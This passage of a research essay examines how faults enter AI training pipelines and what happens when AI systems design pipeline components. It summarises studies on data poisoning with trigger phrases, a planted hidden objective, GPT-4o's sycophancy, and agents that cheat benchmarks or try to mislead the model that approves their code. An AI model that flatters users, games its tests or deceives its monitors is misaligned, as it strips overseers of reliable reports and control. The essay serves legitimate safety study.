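In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models that had started from different initial parameters. A simplified version of the theory explains why a shared start would help. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that teacher and student share, and suppose that learning to love owls moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\varepsilon u$. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the model's token scores on number sequences with respect to its parameters. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon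 Ju$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^\top J u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|Ju\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for owls, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the number scores. In a network with different starting parameters, the direction $u$ may be unrelated to a preference for owls, so the calculation does not show that the student would move towards one.

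Later experiments suggest that a shared start matters a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a trait as transferred when the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows their results for number sequences. Both models were Pythias in every row except the last, which paired a Pythia with an OLMo.

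| What teacher and student had in common | Runs with transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched how often it began a sequence with each number. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. Some of the signal may therefore lie in which numbers the teacher prefers. These preferences are easy to measure, but a person checking the data for references to owls would see no connection.

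Ordinary text can carry a trait between model families more easily than number sequences can. Tang and Yen found that students trained on a teacher's answers to science questions could inherit its willingness to accept harm, even when they came from a different model family. Using another family's model to write SFT data would reduce the risk from number sequences, but it wouldn't rule out inherited traits.

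### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals with different weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

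An invented example shows how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 0.5 ahead. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal a weight of $1-w$, the flattering answer's overall lead is

$$0.5w - 0.2(1-w).$$

The next table uses the formula for the optimum of preference optimisation, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives each answer half the time.

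| Weight of user ratings | Lead of the flattering answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0.2 | −0.06 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 69% |

This can happen even when both signals work, because the fault lies in how the developer combined them. Thumbs-down ratings usually do mean that something went wrong, and the main signal still rewards candour.

The user ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested separately. Its explanation was an early assessment and included no experiment that removed only the new reward.

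The model did well in OpenAI's tests of its behaviour and in a trial with a small number of users. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model tracked sycophancy. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will do better on both. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

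The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took only about a day because the company still had the older model and did not need to train the habit out of the new one.

### How one personality spread goblins

In a later case, a reward affected models beyond the one it was meant for. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose.

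The first clue was that responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The company then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

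The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of the creatures increased with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers also ended up in later training data. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

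OpenAI dropped the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress those words. The mentions of goblins were harmless, but a model could pass on a worse habit in the same way. A slight bias in advice would be much harder to trace than an unusual word, which is easy to count.

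### Looking for a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a more serious fault. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited the ones they had left out of this training, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would favour.

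Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three found the objective. Their methods included looking for relevant features with sparse autoencoders, searching the training data and writing prompts meant to draw out the hidden behaviour. The team that did not find it could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data.

The biases were fictional and the training was designed to produce this objective, so the study doesn't show that an ordinary flaw in a reward model would produce a similar one. It does suggest that access to a model's training data and parameters can matter a great deal when people investigate unexpected behaviour.

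### 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

The smallest fault by share of the data comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious documents to a training corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They wanted each model to produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

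The attack worked at every model size with 250 malicious documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the corpus. The researchers suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could make up for the dilution.

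Other behaviours may not follow the same rule. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so adding clean text does little to change how the model responds to the phrase. A large share of the corpus, however, is relevant to values such as honesty. To change how models answered questions about AI behaviour, Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens, over a thousand times as many as the 250 documents contained.

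Souly and colleagues also planted a switch from English to German, which weakened slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text. They did not test whether either behaviour would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. When they planted a fault during fine-tuning instead, the number of malicious examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

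### Comparing the faults

The table leaves out Anthropic's planted objective, which depended on a whole training process designed to produce it.

| Fault | Size | Breadth of effect | Survival | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in SFT data | 6,000 examples | Many unrelated subjects | Mostly removed by good examples, with traces on similar prompts | Visible in the code, but standard questions can miss what remains |
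| Numbers from a biased teacher | The whole fine-tuning set | Usually one preference, sometimes misalignment | No test of later stages in these studies | Almost impossible by reading the data |
| User ratings in GPT-4o's reward | One of several signals | Tone and advice in many conversations | Ended when OpenAI restored the old version | Missed by formal tests, clear within days of release |
| Reward for the Nerdy personality | One of many rewards | One habit of style | Also appeared in a later model | Easy to count once people noticed it |
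| Malicious pretraining documents | 250 documents | One response to one phrase | Weakened by clean pretraining, untested in post-training | Hidden unless the phrase appears |

The size of a fault does not reliably predict how much behaviour it will change. The 250 documents were a tiny share of their corpus and affected a single response, while the insecure code made up the whole fine-tuning set and affected behaviour on many subjects. But a small share of SFT data can also matter. Google DeepMind made Gemini 3 Flash blackmail more often by replacing the answers to 89 of 10,000 prompts. None of the examples shows a similarly small number of pretraining documents changing a model's general values.

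Later training does not reliably remove a fault. It can pass the fault on, as it did with the goblins, and deleting the examples that show a fault may not remove the fault, as Google DeepMind found with blackmail and date confusion.

Developers can trace a fault more easily if they keep the components separate and save records of each. OpenAI could connect the mentions of goblins to one reward because it could score the same answers with that reward alone. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI could only say that each might have contributed.

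## If one component were handed to an AI system to design, which would carry the most influence?

Developers could limit an AI system's part in building the next model by letting it design only one component. It might select the pretraining data, write the SFT answers, label the preference pairs or build the reward model. People would choose everything else and write the tests the finished model has to pass.

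The proposal is attractive because the AI system would have a clearly limited task and no say over what counts as success. People can also make their own version of the component, train the same pipeline with each version and compare the finished models. But the proposal assumes that one component can't decide how the whole model behaves, and whether that is true depends partly on settings that people would still control. In the first section's example with two possible answers, a reward with the wrong sign had little effect at a high $\beta$ but decided the outcome at a low one. A developer who delegates the reward model can therefore limit the damage from a bad one by keeping $\beta$ high, although this also limits the benefit of a good one.

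### What developers already delegate

Developers have delegated preference labels to AI systems since at least 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles for a harmless assistant and had a language model apply them. The model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers to produce the SFT data. It also judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

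As a check, crowdworkers compared the finished models and preferred the assistant trained on AI labels to earlier ones trained on human harmfulness labels. Part of this preference may come from their being instructed to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, since the new method was designed to avoid evasive answers.

Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, whereas a short list of principles is easy to read. But the reward model learns from the labels the AI system produces using those principles, so someone who reads only the principles won't know how the system applied them.

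Model-written SFT answers are also common. Developers choose the prompts and the teacher model, then filter the answers, but filtering may not remove all of the teacher's traits.

The best-known example of an AI system designing reward functions comes from robotics. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and asked it to write the reward. They trained a robot with each version, scored it with a human-written measure of success that GPT-4 could not change, and gave GPT-4 the results so that it could improve the reward. On 24 of 29 tasks, GPT-4's rewards worked at least as well as those written by experts. By contrast, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, in which a language model also writes the measure of success. This removes the human-made test that the delegation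 proposal relies on.

Automated methods also choose pretraining data. *RegMix-D* (2026) describes an earlier method, RegMix, which trains small models on different data mixes and uses the results to predict the loss for other mixes. People choose the sources, and the method sets only their proportions. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, gave AI agents more freedom. The agents wrote programs that picked about 2.6% of a corpus of 553 million documents, using features such as length, topic and repetition. The researchers scored each program by training small models on a sample of the documents it picked.

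In larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters, the two best programs beat three human-designed selection methods, but a random sample did just as well on validation loss, with 0.7055 bits per byte against 0.7064 and 0.7065 for the agents' programs. One program beat the random sample on a set of 22 tasks, but the margin was about the size of the difference between repeated runs of that program. The random sample had an advantage on validation loss because the validation text came from the same corpus, which NVIDIA had already filtered. Still, the agents' design had little influence on average here, and no test covered the models' values.

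*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) handed almost all of post-training to AI agents. Each agent chose its own data and method, and had ten hours on one processor to improve a small base model on one benchmark. The researchers scored the models on questions the agents were not allowed to train on, and a language model checked for cheating. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own tuned models and 18.1% for base models given solved examples. Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. One brought Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of using software functions, where Google's more general version scored 67%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on test questions or submitting a model someone else had already tuned.

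Scores have risen since then. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 36.4% on a newer version of the benchmark, though on different hardware and with many datasets already downloaded. They also raised a Qwen model's score from 13.1% to 30.0% by fine-tuning it on records of successful post-training runs.

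### Delegating safety training

Anthropic researchers have also delegated safety training to an AI agent, which uses fine-tuning to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human involvement (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, *A3*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the broader question of whether language models could help to align themselves.

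*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed methods and data for training models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could use almost any method that took about half an hour on one processor, but not benchmark data or answers copied from a stronger model.

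For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model scored $s_0$ before training and $s$ afterwards, with 1 as the best possible score, this share was

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

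The researchers rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at knowledge questions, mathematics or following instructions. For each failure, they tried the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had not seen. They then tested the method that did best on larger models and with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. For every failure, the top method improved the score on the unseen benchmark. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

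Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. But the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results.

The last experiment came closest to the delegation proposal. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten failures in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but could not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, which contained only about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint's alignment score on Petri to 65%. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored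 72%.

This suggests that one small component can have a large effect, but the comparison is biased in favour of Sonnet's data. The checkpoint had already had some alignment-related SFT, which may explain part of the score. Sonnet was also optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final figures, whereas Petri was an independent test in the experiments on small models. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

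### Comparing the components

The table uses results from earlier sections. They come from different models and tests, so they support only a rough comparison.

| Component | Average influence | Worst-case influence | Survival through later stages | Ease of inspection | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining data | Large for ability, but removing text about AI lowered misaligned choices only from 34% to 28% | 250 documents planted a response to one phrase, and billions of tokens of aligned stories lowered misaligned choices to 9% | About two thirds for aligned stories, with little effect on OpenAI's agentic tasks | People can read a selection rule but not the whole corpus | Very high: about 20,000 processor hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model |
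| SFT answers | Large: Llama 2 13B's safety score rose from 33 to 92 | 6,000 answers with insecure code caused misalignment on many subjects | High for Gemini's safety, mixed for Olmo's values, low for faulty arithmetic | People can read the answers but may miss traits in the choice of words | Low for retraining, higher if people write the answers |
| Preference labels | Moderate: 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0 | Pairs with opposite values raised support for abortion by 84 points | RLVR changed Olmo's values little | Single labels are easy to check, patterns are harder | Moderate: new labels and another round of preference optimisation |
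| Reward model | From 1 point between similar reward models to 9 between different designs | An added reward probably helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic | A rewarded habit reached a later OpenAI model through its SFT data | Low: accuracy on standard tests predicts training results poorly | Moderate: a new reward model and another PPO run |
| Reinforcement learning tasks and checking programs | Large for mathematics: Qwen2.5 7B rose from 35% to 76% | Training on flawed tasks led to attempted sabotage in 12% of cases | Chat safety training left misbehaviour in agentic tasks | People can read the code but may miss flaws that a model can exploit | High for long runs: four weeks on 200 processors for Olmo 3.1 Think |

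The SFT answers would probably carry the most influence over values and safety in a typical pipeline. SFT produced most of the safety gain in Llama 2, and the later stages hardly changed Gemini's safety. An AI system that writes the answers also supplies every word the model learns to copy, and some of those word choices carry the system's own traits. A system that selects pretraining documents but can't write new ones has less freedom, because it can choose only among existing texts.

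The preference labels or the reward model could have more influence if the developer optimises strongly against them. An AI system that labels 100,000 existing pairs contributes at most one bit per pair, or about 12.5 kilobytes. But a few bits can be enough to choose between behaviours the model can already produce, especially at a low $\beta$. The tasks and checking programs play a similar role in long reinforcement learning.

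For knowledge and ability, the pretraining data would matter most if the AI system could choose from a wide range of material. The AutoData result doesn't contradict this, because its agents started with a corpus that others had already cleaned.

### How an audit can miss concentrated errors

Suppose an AI system labels 100,000 preference pairs and gets 500 wrong. An error rate of 0.5% sounds harmless, but all 500 errors are among the 800 pairs about one topic, such as the risks of a particular drug. On that topic, 62.5% of the labels are wrong. An auditor checks 200 pairs chosen at random. The probability that none of them is wrong is about

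$$(1 - 0.005)^{200} \approx 0.37.$$

There is another 37% chance that the sample contains exactly one error, which the auditor could easily take for an isolated mistake. So about three times out of four, the auditor finds at most one error and probably approves the dataset.

The concentration also makes the errors more harmful. Suppose the model initially gives the right answer on the drug half the time, and treat the topic as a single question. Only 37.5% of the labels favour the right answer, so by the DPO formula from the section on values, its odds at $\beta = 0.1$ become

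$$\left(\frac{0.375}{0.625}\right)^{10} \approx 0.006.$$

The model now answers correctly about 0.6% of the time. If the 500 errors were spread evenly over all topics, 99.5% of the labels on each topic would be right and the model would almost always answer correctly. The results of real training would be less extreme, since the model could also learn something useful from the other 99,200 pairs.

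Sampling by topic solves this particular problem. If every topic has 800 pairs, there are 125 topics, and checking five pairs from each takes 625 checks. The chance that all five pairs about the drug are labelled correctly is only $0.375^5$, or 0.7%. A random sample of 600 pairs would include at least one error 95% of the time, but the auditor would find about three on average and might not notice that they concern the same drug.

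Sampling by topic works only if the auditor picks categories that match the errors. If the AI system mislabels pairs whenever a user mentions being elderly, for instance, each topic might contain only a few errors. Each example could also look fine on its own, as with the Gemini training data in which reasonable requests for clarification added up to a bad habit. With subliminal learning, the auditor may find no readable sign of the trait in the data.

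### Other checks on a delegated component

The most direct check is to replace the AI system's component with one made by people, retrain the model and compare the results. This is practical for SFT and preference data. Pretraining data requires a new pretraining run, so developers may have to rely on small models, as Meng and colleagues did while searching for a selection rule.

The comparison can show only the differences that developers test for. It also misses faults that both versions share, which can happen if the people who made the second version used the same AI system for help. Replacing the preference labels won't reveal a trait that the AI system's answers have already introduced into the SFT data.

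A fair comparison also needs fresh test data if the AI system has tried many versions. If it produces 150 equally good datasets and random variation between runs changes each score by about 2 points, the best score will be about 5 points above the true average by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own comparison with human researchers.

Developers could also choose a designer built on a different base model from the one they are training. Subliminal learning from number sequences was much rarer between models with different architectures than between those sharing a base model. Reward models inherit biases from their base models, so using a second model family could also reveal which preferences come from the designer.

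Reward models built on base models from different families can still share faults, such as a bias towards confident answers. Ordinary text can carry a trait from one family to another. A reward model from another family may also work less well in PPO.

Finally, developers can compare the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, even if they can't find anything suspicious in the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions of a model the same 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated the average difference

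$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}\big(h^{\text{after}}_j - h^{\text{before}}_j\big),$$

where $h_j$ is the list of numbers in a middle layer. They translated this difference into related words, then added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its answers changed. For a model that had learned to love cats from number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats.

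The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, with 50 questions. But the method mostly revealed the subject rather than the details, and it worked only when the fine-tuning data were narrow. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace, and when the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In the audit example, the faulty topic makes up only 0.8% of the data, so this method would probably miss it too.

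### Can the rest of the pipeline contain a bad component?

Later training can repair some faults, as reinforcement learning did with faulty arithmetic in SFT data, but only if it trains against the fault. If later stages hardly change safety-related behaviour, as with Gemini, they might not remove a safety fault that came from SFT.

Tests can also keep a bad component out. Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that approved its code. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became the method that the researchers reported. They argue that this kind of work is comparatively safe to delegate because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than people's opinions, determine whether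 a method works.

The count includes only cheating that the monitor detected, and the researchers acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A narrow fault can also be hard to see in the overall score on a broad test. If the drug from the audit example comes up in 0.8% of test questions, a model that gets all of them wrong loses at most 0.8 points overall.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a broader plan, in which AI systems take over more and more of alignment research, and argue that serious errors could go unnoticed even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems with the same parameters and training data are also likely to make related mistakes, so their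 agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a developer uses three checks, each of which misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of faults get past all three. But if half of each check's misses come from a weakness that all three share, at least 5% get through, fifty times as many. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. The hidden benchmark was a more independent check.

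The disagreement is partly about which tasks people can test. Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI systems can do well on tasks with clear criteria, but doubt that good results on available tests show how an advanced model will behave in situations too dangerous to test. They expect the problem to get worse if AI systems also write the tests, because every method optimised for a flawed test will inherit its flaws. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. They also had to know about the ten failures in advance. Sonnet's dataset had to avoid making any of them much worse, but it could have introduced another that nobody had thought to test.
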